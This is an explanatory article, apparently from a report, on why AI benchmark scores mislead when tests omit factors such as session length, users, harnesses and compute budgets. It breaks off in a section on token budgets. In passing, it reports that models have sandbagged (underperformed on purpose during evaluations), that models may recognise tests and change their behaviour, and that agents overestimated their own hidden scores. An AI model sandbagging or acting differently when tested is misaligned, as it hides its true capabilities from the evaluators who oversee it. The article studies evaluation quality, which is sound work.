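# What benchmark scores say about deployed AI systems when the metric omits a relevant factor

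## What a benchmark score measures and what it can leave out

AI developers, customers and regulators compare AI systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where these scores did not reflect a drop in reliability. Researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet the models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

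The *metric* is the number computed from benchmark results, such as a pass rate. The *target quantity* is what readers want to learn from that number about deployed use, such as the share of real conversations in which a model gives unsafe advice. An *omitted factor* is a condition that affects deployed behaviour but is absent from the metric, or that the test holds at a value unlike the one in real use. With the warm models, the benchmarks lacked whatever features of ordinary conversation brought out the errors, so the scores overstated those models' reliability.

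### Kinds of validity

Psychologists met the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability or tendency its makers say it measures. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, where players see messages saying they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The site times players accurately, but speed at sudoku is poor evidence of intelligence.

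One way to check construct validity is to see whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly and benchmarks for different concepts rank them differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and correlated the model rankings for every pair. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Weak agreement is not necessarily a flaw, since two benchmarks may define "bias" in different and equally defensible ways. A more serious problem is that rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. Developers often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a commercial model, so a better "bias" score may largely reflect better reasoning.

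*External validity* is how far a result obtained under test conditions holds under other conditions, here deployment. *Internal validity* is whether high scorers have the ability in question. Which of the two a flaw affects depends on what the score is taken to show. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token limit, a cap on the amount of text a model may process. If readers take the score as a measure of the model's underlying ability, the limit distorts the measurement, which is a problem of internal validity. If the benchmark is explicitly limited to one model with one token budget and one scaffold (the software around the model), the measurement may be sound, and a problem of external validity arises when someone applies the score to a deployment with a larger budget.

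A benchmark has *predictive validity* if its scores forecast an outcome observed later. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, examines this kind of question along with a stricter one, *incremental validity*, which is whether a benchmark adds information beyond a general indicator of capability. The stricter question matters because Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept. A benchmark can seem to predict an outcome only because stronger models do better at nearly everything.

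### Messick's two threats

The psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), described two ways a test fails. It may cover too little of what it should measure (*construct underrepresentation*), or its scores may also reflect something else (*construct-irrelevant variance*). He thought both affect every test to some degree.

AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, is an example of underrepresentation when researchers use it to test language models. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that a good score therefore would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Leaving out large numbers biases the estimate upward.

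Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers score too low. A strict output format can have the same effect on language models, because a model that answers correctly but in the wrong format gets no credit. Irrelevant easiness arises when some test-takers already know the material. The AI counterpart is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close variants of them. Bean and colleagues note that scores dropped significantly when researchers replaced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with new questions of a similar kind, and they think contamination is the likely cause.

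Which factors count as irrelevant depends on how the score will be used. Messick granted that if the only aim is to predict performance in a role that requires reading, reading skill belongs in the score. Similarly, a company whose software can only process model output in a fixed format wants the score to include formatting difficulty, while a researcher studying mathematical knowledge wants it excluded. Listing the factors a benchmark omits therefore requires first naming the target quantity. The direction of the bias from omitting a factor depends on how that factor relates to both the predictor and the outcome.

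### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A *capability* is what a system can do, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws this distinction and cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that call for attention to propensities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still produce a worse one because it favours one gender or age group whenever that information is present.

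The two call for different mathematics. In item response theory, a statistical theory of testing, the probability of success rises steadily with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can hurt in excess as well as in deficiency, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

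P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_lower)) · σ(a(b_upper − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, the two values of b mark the limits of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. For example, suppose the options are $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average they pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance, a very cautious one takes the certain $10, and only a chooser in between takes the 50% chance, which has the best average return.

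Researchers tested four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge, on six families of models. Capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The experiment somewhat favoured that result, because the researchers had pushed the models' tendencies in one direction or the other and had written easy questions so that ability would not limit the scores. The result is still relevant to ordinary benchmarks. A computing budget that is too small can hide a capability and bias the score downward. A test that gives a model no chance to flatter or take risks can miss a propensity, and if that propensity is harmful, the system will look safer than it is.

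### Where a factor drops out

Some factors never vary in a test. If an evaluator gives every model the same token limit, the results don't show how the models would perform with a larger one. Someone has to run the test again with a larger limit to find out, because reanalyzing the existing results can't provide that information.

Other factors vary across a benchmark's questions, but the published score hides their effect. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. An average that gave the two countries equal weight would be about 46%, which understates accuracy on the questions about the United States and overstates it on those about Ethiopia. This omission is easier to repair, provided that the evaluators kept and released the result for each question. *AI Evaluation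 Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this practice, saying that the lack of such data makes existing validity problems worse.

A scoring rule can also leave out a consequence that matters to users. In another study that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) wrote code that worked but still needed significant work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists readability and long-term maintainability among the qualities that agent benchmarks often miss. A pass rate that counts only whether such code runs overstates how useful the code is. If the evaluators saved the code, they can score it under a better rule without running the agent again.

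Any of these omissions can affect the factors that most often separate a test from deployed use:

- **Tools and computing budget:** the software, tools and amount of computation that a model has to work with.
- **Users:** the people who write the requests and judge or act on the answers.
- **Volume and length of use:** how many times a system runs, and how long a conversation or task lasts.
- **Test recognition:** whether a model recognises that it is under test and behaves differently as a result.
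- **Changes between versions:** tasks on which a new version fails where the old one succeeded, or the reverse, while the average barely moves.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In a review led from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark makers guard against such problems. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened those for relevance and kept 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445.

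One reviewer coded each article using a fixed set of questions about its concept, task, metric and claims, and a second reviewer mapped the answers onto a simpler list of options for counting. Reviewers coded 46 randomly chosen articles twice. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so small differences between the percentages below deserve little weight.

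| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the concept it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used exact matching to score at least some answers | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

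When articles did define what they measured, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, as with "harmlessness". The last row matters most for deployed use. About two thirds of the articles offered no comparison with a more realistic setting, so their readers cannot tell how large the error in a score is or whether the score is too high or too low. The review does not estimate these errors either, because it only counted missing checks. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

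### One score, several claims

A benchmark with gaps may still be good evidence for something. Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning of test scores, not to the test itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turns that principle into a procedure for AI evaluation. The first step is to identify what the claim is about. It may be about a *criterion*, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook, or a *construct*, such as mathematical reasoning, which cannot be measured directly. The next step is to ask whether the benchmark measured the same thing. If it measured something else, the last step is to ask whether the score bears on the claim directly or only through a construct.

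Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a fairly small step to infer that the system will also do well on textbook linear algebra, and a researcher can test this by giving it the textbook questions. Inferring that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much larger step, which would require evidence that the olympiad score agrees with other measures of reasoning and does not simply reflect memorisation.

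Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same analysis to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about accuracy on questions of this kind mainly requires that GPQA cover the relevant topics and that the result hold in other settings. A claim about specialised scientific questions in general also requires evidence that the result holds outside the multiple-choice format. A claim about general reasoning that transfers beyond human specialisms requires an argument about the construct itself, which accuracy on GPQA alone cannot supply.

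Messick treated every kind of validity as part of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues disagree with him on this point and accept that a score that reliably predicts a useful outcome may be valid for that use even if its meaning is disputed. This rule is sensible for a buyer with a stable application but risky when the application changes. A correlation found with one set of tools and users may not hold if either changes, and a buyer who doesn't know why the score predicts the outcome can't tell which changes might break the correlation. Regulators face a version of this problem, since Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

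### The evaluation gap

Claims about deployed use go well beyond what a benchmark measures. Bengio and colleagues conclude that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem they call the *evaluation gap*. They attribute it partly to poor measurement, since models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, and partly to the variety of real use, which no set of tests can fully anticipate. In one medical study they cite, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Their summary does not give the rate of such answers, so it shows that these failures occur but not how common they are.

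Bengio and colleagues judge that benchmark scores often overestimate how useful a system will be, because controlled tests leave out the complexity of real work. Scores can also underestimate how dangerous a system is. Models in experiments have underperformed during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging, and a model given more computing power after release may be able to do things it could not do in the test. A single score could therefore lead a developer to expect too much benefit for its customers and too little harm.

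## How leaving out a factor biases a score

A benchmark runs a model under one mix of conditions, and users run it under another. Write z for a condition, such as a long session in Chinese with a search tool, and Y(m, z) for how model m behaves under it, for instance the share of sessions in which it fails. Each condition makes up some share of the test and some share of real use. The score and the target quantity are then two averages of the same behaviour, with both sums running over every condition:

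score(m) = Σ test share(z) × Y(m, z)

target(m) = Σ deployment share(z) × Y(m, z)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the error in the score:

target(m) − score(m) = Σ [deployment share(z) − test share(z)] × Y(m, z)

A positive gap means the score is too optimistic if Y counts failures and too pessimistic if Y counts successes. Some writers reverse the order of subtraction. For example, *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the deployed figure from the test figure.

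The gap is zero if the two mixes are the same, because every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if z does not affect behaviour. Y is then a constant that can be taken outside the sum, and the brackets add up to zero because each set of shares adds up to 1. A factor can therefore bias a score only if it affects behaviour and its mix differs between the test and real use. Even then, errors may cancel by chance, as when a test has too many hard questions, which lowers the score, and too few long sessions, which raises it.

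With only two conditions, A and B, the formula shrinks to a product:

gap = [deployment share(B) − test share(B)] × [Y(m, B) − Y(m, A)]

So if failures are commoner in long sessions and the test has too few of them, the reported failure rate is too low.

These formulas don't include the number of test questions, so running ten times as many short sessions only narrows the margin of error around the wrong score. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore lists a large enough sample and test inputs that represent deployment as separate requirements for a safety evaluation.

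The formula assumes that a model behaves the same way in the test and in use whenever z is the same, and that one scoring rule applies to both. Either assumption can fail. Kaur notes that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, so an evaluator can change the rate without changing the model. The list of conditions may also be incomplete. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes differences that a model can detect in a text from those it cannot, such as attributes of the person who wrote it. Reweighting can correct for the first kind, but the second needs something like a worst-case bound.

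### Wrong level, wrong ranking, wrong direction

Take two imaginary models and a test made up entirely of short sessions. In real use, 40% of sessions are long.

| | Failures in short sessions | Failures in long sessions | Test result | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 6% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Model 2 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 4.6% |

The last column is the weighted average, which for model 1 is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.6%.

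The test gets the *level* of both scores wrong, understating failures by 1.6 percentage points for model 1 and 3.6 points for model 2. This matters most to someone who needs the number itself. For example, a hospital that accepts a failure rate of up to 3% would approve either model based on the test result, even though both models' actual failure rates are above 3%.

The test also ranks the two models in the wrong order, so a customer who relies on it to choose between them will buy model 2. An equal error in both scores would have left the order unchanged. The order flips because the two errors differ by 2 points, which is more than model 2's 1-point lead on the test. The bias in a comparison follows the same formula as before, with the difference between the two models' behaviour in place of Y. A factor that adds the same number of points to every model's failure rate therefore biases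 each model's score but not the differences between models. In this example the two models have equal failure rates when 20% of sessions are long, so model 2 is the better choice for a customer whose sessions are nearly all short.

Suppose that model 2 is the successor to model 1. The developer reports that failures have halved, while users see them rise by more than a quarter, from 3.6% to 4.6%. The developer has the *direction of change* wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for a wrong ranking as long as the mix of use stays the same, but a new release can also change the mix. Suppose a model 3 fails in 1.5% of short sessions and 5% of long ones, beating model 1 in both. A developer who tests with 40% long sessions would correctly rank model 3 first and predict that failures will fall from 3.6% to 2.9%. If users then trust model 3 with longer work and long sessions grow to 70% of the total,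 failures rise to 3.95%, so the developer gets the direction of change wrong despite ranking the models correctly.

### Measured cases

Liu and colleagues gave requests in several languages to agents that call software tools, and found error rates that behave much like those of the imaginary models. The agents often understood a Chinese request and chose the right tool, but filled in its settings in Chinese where the software expected English. Granite 4.0-H-Small had the lowest error rate of five models in English, at 4.0%, and GPT-5 had the second highest, at 13.5%. In Chinese, GPT-5 had the lowest, at 28.5%, compared with 40.5% for Granite. An English-only test therefore understates errors for all five models. By the gap formula, it also ranks Granite and GPT-5 in the wrong order for any customer whose Chinese requests exceed about 44% of the total.

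Omitting a factor can also make scores far too high or too low while barely changing the order of the models. *RealSWE* (2026) compared coding agents on a benchmark's original problem statements and on the sparser requests that real users tend to write. All seven models did worse on the realistic requests, losing between 10.3% and 16.2% of their original scores, so the benchmark overstated their success. Because the losses were similar, the order changed little, though MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, past Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The gap between MiMo and Qwen shifted by 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3), which is decent evidence that realistic requests hurt Qwen more. It is weaker evidence about which of the two is better, because the interval is for the shift in the gap rather than the gap itself.

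The level error also depended on the type of work. Average success fell by 9.1 points for fixing bugs but only 3.7 for adding features, so a team that mostly asks for new features should expect a smaller drop than the overall average.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) is closer to a direct check on the formula. It gives agents long engineering tasks with some example cases to develop against, then scores their solutions on hidden cases. In nine of its 21 tasks, the examples were of the same kind as the hidden cases. In five of those nine, the development score was at most 3.1 points too high, which is roughly what the formula predicts when the mixes agree. In the other four, the gap was larger even though the cases were alike. One likely reason is that the agent had worked on the example cases but had never seen the hidden ones, and this difference is also a condition.

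Development scores overstated performance more when the hidden cases tested something the examples did not, and they also became a worse guide to which solution was best. Across the 21 tasks, the more the scores overstated performance, the less of the gain from ideal selection was captured by choosing solutions on those scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Ranking by development scores alone would have moved Google's Gemini 4 Argon from eighth place to fifth. In a task that required turning drawings into computer models of parts, Argon rebuilt the example cases exactly but not similar hidden ones.

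The agents expected a gap of 5.5 points between their development and hidden scores, about a third of the actual gap. When asked to predict their hidden scores directly, all fourteen models guessed too high, by 21 points on average.

### Several missing factors at once

A real benchmark usually leaves out more than one factor. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) writes the gap as a sum of contributions, one for each assumption behind the benchmark, but warns that the split is approximate and depends on the order in which evaluators relax the assumptions.

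Suppose a medical chatbot fails in 2% of short sessions with doctors, 4% of long sessions with doctors, 5% of short sessions with patients and 13% of long sessions with patients. The benchmark covers only short sessions with doctors, but all real use consists of long sessions with patients, so the benchmark understates the failure rate by 11 percentage points. An evaluator who lengthens the sessions first and then switches from doctors to patients will attribute 2 points to session length and 9 to the users. One who switches to patients first will attribute 3 points to the users and 8 to session length. Both are right, and their answers differ because the two changes together add 11 points, while their separate effects sum to only 5.

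For this reason, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* treats the contributions as a rough guide to what to test first. An assumption whose contribution is large across several orders is probably important. Testing one factor at a time is also risky. In the example, an evaluator who only tried longer sessions with doctors would have found a 2-point difference and might have stopped there.

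### Predicting deployed failures across models

Researchers also use benchmark scores to try to forecast how often a new model will fail in deployment. They fit a line to the scores and deployed failure rates of many earlier models, then use it to predict the new model's failure rate from its score. A missing factor can distort that line even when every score is accurate.

Let F be a model's deployed failure rate, S its failure rate on the benchmark and L the share of its real sessions that are long. The *long regression* includes both predictors, and the *short regression* leaves out L. A third line describes how L varies with S across the models:

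F = a + b·S + c·L + error

F = a′ + b′·S + error

L = k + d·S + error

Putting the third line into the first and collecting the terms in S gives the slope of the short regression:

b′ = b + c·d

The short slope equals the slope with L held fixed, plus the omitted factor's effect times its association with the predictor. Statisticians call this Cochran's formula, and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a regression textbook, proves it by showing that the leftover errors are uncorrelated with S, which confirms that the result is the least-squares fit. The formula is algebraic, so it holds in any dataset, whether or not long sessions cause failures. Calling b the "true" slope, however, assumes that the long regression omits nothing else that matters. The bias is zero if c or d is zero, and otherwise has the same sign as their product.

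Suppose the true relation is F = S + 0.05·L, with all quantities in percent. The same benchmark then looks very different under two patterns of use.

| Benchmark failures | Long sessions, pattern A | Deployed failures, pattern A | Long sessions, pattern B | Deployed failures, pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 4.5% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 4.5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 3% | 30% | 4.5% | 50% | 5.5% |
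| 4% | 10% | 4.5% | 70% | 7.5% |

In pattern A, users give the longest work to the best models. Then d is −20, so the short slope is 1 + 0.05 × (−20) = 0, and the benchmark looks uninformative. In pattern B, users give the longest work to the weakest models, perhaps because those models are cheap. Then d is +20 and the short slope is 2, so the benchmark looks twice as informative as it is.

If a customer with 30% long sessions switches from the model with 4% benchmark failures to the one with 1%, the customer's failure rate will fall by 3 points, from 5.5% to 2.5%. The line fitted to pattern A predicts no change, and the line fitted to pattern B predicts a fall of 6 points.

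*Long Story Short* (2021) extends the bias formula beyond linear models. It shows that the more of the variation in the outcome the included factors explain, the less bias the omitted ones can cause. Recording a few major facts about how people use each model therefore limits the bias that unrecorded facts can cause.

This kind of bias is *confounding*, which differs from the bias caused by holding a factor at an unrepresentative value. In the four-model example, the tests were sound, but session length varied among the models' users and was correlated with the scores. A researcher who records session length can correct the estimate without rerunning the benchmark. For models 1 and 2, 40% of sessions in use were long, so session length could not confound the comparison, and adding it to a regression would change nothing. The test failed because it contained no long sessions. That kind of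 error can mislead someone evaluating a single model, whereas confounding arises only in a comparison across several models.

The regression formula can describe the reversal between models 1 and 2 only if the omitted variable is changed to each model's extra failure rate in long sessions, which is 4 points for model 1 and 9 for model 2. Each point of this extra rate adds 0.4 points to the failure rate in use, and the extra rate falls by 5 points for each 1-point rise in test failures. The short slope is therefore 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1, so each 1-point drop in test failures goes with a 1-point rise in failures in use. Nobody can add this variable to the regression from existing records, because a short-session test doesn't measure it.

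### When a proxy can replace an outcome

Medical researchers often judge a treatment by a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for a slower or rarer outcome such as death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of how a surrogate can mislead. Patients with frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death, and doctors had drugs to suppress those beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the arrhythmia in 75% of recruited patients, and the investigators then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final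 count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The proxy improved while deaths more than doubled. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate (the proxy) that is positively associated with the outcome. Model 2 above would be a software example if earlier models with fewer failures in short sessions had also had fewer failures in use.

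A few months before the CAST report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had set out when a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a comparison of treatments. A test that finds no effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for no effect on the outcome. To make this checkable he required that, once the history of the surrogate is known, the rate of the true outcome should not depend on the treatment. In simplified form:

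P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, because otherwise a difference between treatments on the surrogate would not imply any difference in the outcome. Premature heartbeats met this requirement but failed the main condition. In CAST, patients whose arrhythmia the drugs had suppressed died more often than patients on placebo, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way other than through the surrogate.

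For a benchmark, the "treatment" is the choice of one model over another and the surrogate is the score. The criterion then requires two models with the same score to fail at the same rate in deployment. The models fine-tuned to sound warm break this rule, because they scored about as well as the others but made many more errors. In the terms of the gap formula, the bypass route is any condition missing from the test under which the models differ.

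Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for a given set of treatments. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a benchmark may work reasonably well for comparing two sizes of a model trained the same way but poorly once the developer changes the training method, because the new method may affect behaviour in conditions that the test leaves out.

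Few proxies could pass such a strict test. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets state a looser requirement that a treatment's effects on the surrogate reliably predict its effects on the clinical outcome.

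Even this looser version requires more than a correlation between the two. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a marker can predict which patients survive even when changes in it don't predict changes in survival. If a treatment has a toxic effect unrelated to the marker, an improvement in the marker may still indicate some benefit. But if the toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit that comes through the marker, patients may gain nothing when the marker improves. A training method that reduces failures in short sessions but adds them in long ones could undermine a benchmark in the same way. A developer who wants to base release decisions on a score therefore needs a record of how the score and deployed failures changed with each past release, even if the two are strongly correlated across the models on sale at one time.

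## Tools, scaffolding and computing budget

A language model only reads and writes text. To fix a bug or play a game, it needs other software to pass it the task, carry out its commands and show it the results. This software is called the *harness*, or scaffold. Evaluators choose the harness and set the model's computing budget, but users often run the same model with a different harness and budget. By the gap formula, both differences can bias a score.

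### What a harness does

Most agent harnesses run some version of this loop:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of available tools, such as a command line.
2. The model writes some reasoning and requests an action.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation.
4. If the conversation gets too long for the model to read at once, the harness drops the oldest part or has the model summarise it, which developers call *compaction*.
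5. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on turns, time, money or tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

Changing any of these steps can change the result. *Schema* (2026) describes a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, in which the agent builds an explicit model of each game's rules. In one game the agent revised its rules to identify the active piece. The revision improved predictions on the current level, but without the harness's check on revisions, the rules went from explaining 97.7% of earlier moves to explaining 65.2%. With the check, the final rules reproduced 99.6% of the history.

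A score therefore describes a combination of model, harness and budget. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), an evaluator who leaves out the images in a puzzle game, or lets the agent run commands directly where it previously could not, has created a different test, even though the underlying task is the same. So two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark may measure different things.

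### Scaffolds, settings and hosts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, reports that changing the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems. It found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. A scaffold that lowers one model's score more than another's can also change their ranking, as session length did for models 1 and 2.

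Models don't always perform better in their developer's own scaffold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. It measured each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Neither product outperformed METR's scaffolds for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. One of those scaffolds was ReAct, which is little more than the loop above.

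Sampling settings seem to matter less, at least for simple tests. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (how random the model's output is) for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. With GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions and accuracy near 77%, the standard error of a single run is about 3 points, so the range is weak evidence that the settings had any effect.

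The company that hosts a model can have a larger effect. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts and found differences for every model it tested. Some hosts rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, and others returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from the service that routed the requests, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. For this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as a failure if it still returned an error after three retries, so the differences reflect unreliable service as well as worse answers. Epoch AI does not normally count these errors as failures in its published results.

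These faults mostly lower scores, so the scores tend to understate the model's capability. But a customer who plans to use the same host will face the same failed requests, and a score that excludes them would be too high for that customer. The faults can also distort comparisons over time. Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and evaluators want to test new models at release, so early scores may understate progress.

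### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same set of games with its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, published both scores in September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched the model.

ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains, the score for a completed level is

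level score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a cap for models that beat the baseline. A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels the model does not complete score zero.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction when the conversation gets long.

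OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained two months earlier why this matters. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same pattern.

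| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Adapter's lead (points) | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
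| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The reasoning-effort setting changed Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter. An evaluator who tested only one harness would have misjudged how much the setting matters with the other. ARC Prize's policy is to base each result on a single run, so the small differences among the adapter scores mean little.

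Better harnesses sometimes score higher because they use more computing. *ARC-AGI-3* scores depend on how many actions a model takes in the game, not how much it thinks between them, so extra thinking doesn't lower the score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore compared agents that improve their own harness during a run with a version whose harness stayed fixed, and still found clear benefits on these games. Extra computing doesn't explain Astra's result either, since the adapter used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

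Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score measures how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. ChatGPT and Codex use those features, so the adapter is closer to how Astra runs in OpenAI's products, and the Standard score underestimates how well it would play there by about 37 points. The Standard score is more relevant to a company whose own software discards the model's reasoning between requests. Neither score is a good guide to performance on ordinary office work, because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal.

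Readers also compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the real gain was 55 points, not 92. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't supply the missing adapter comparison because it comes from the public games, while Astra's scores come from a private set.

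### How scores grow with the budget

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of larger token budgets. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They used one simple ReAct-style harness with compaction and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five of them, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

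The researchers recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. If attempt i reached its best score s_i after κ_i tokens, its score at budget t is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Averaging over attempts gives a score for every budget up to the cap, so one set of runs produces the whole curve. The table shows how much scores rose beyond the budgets typical of published evaluations.

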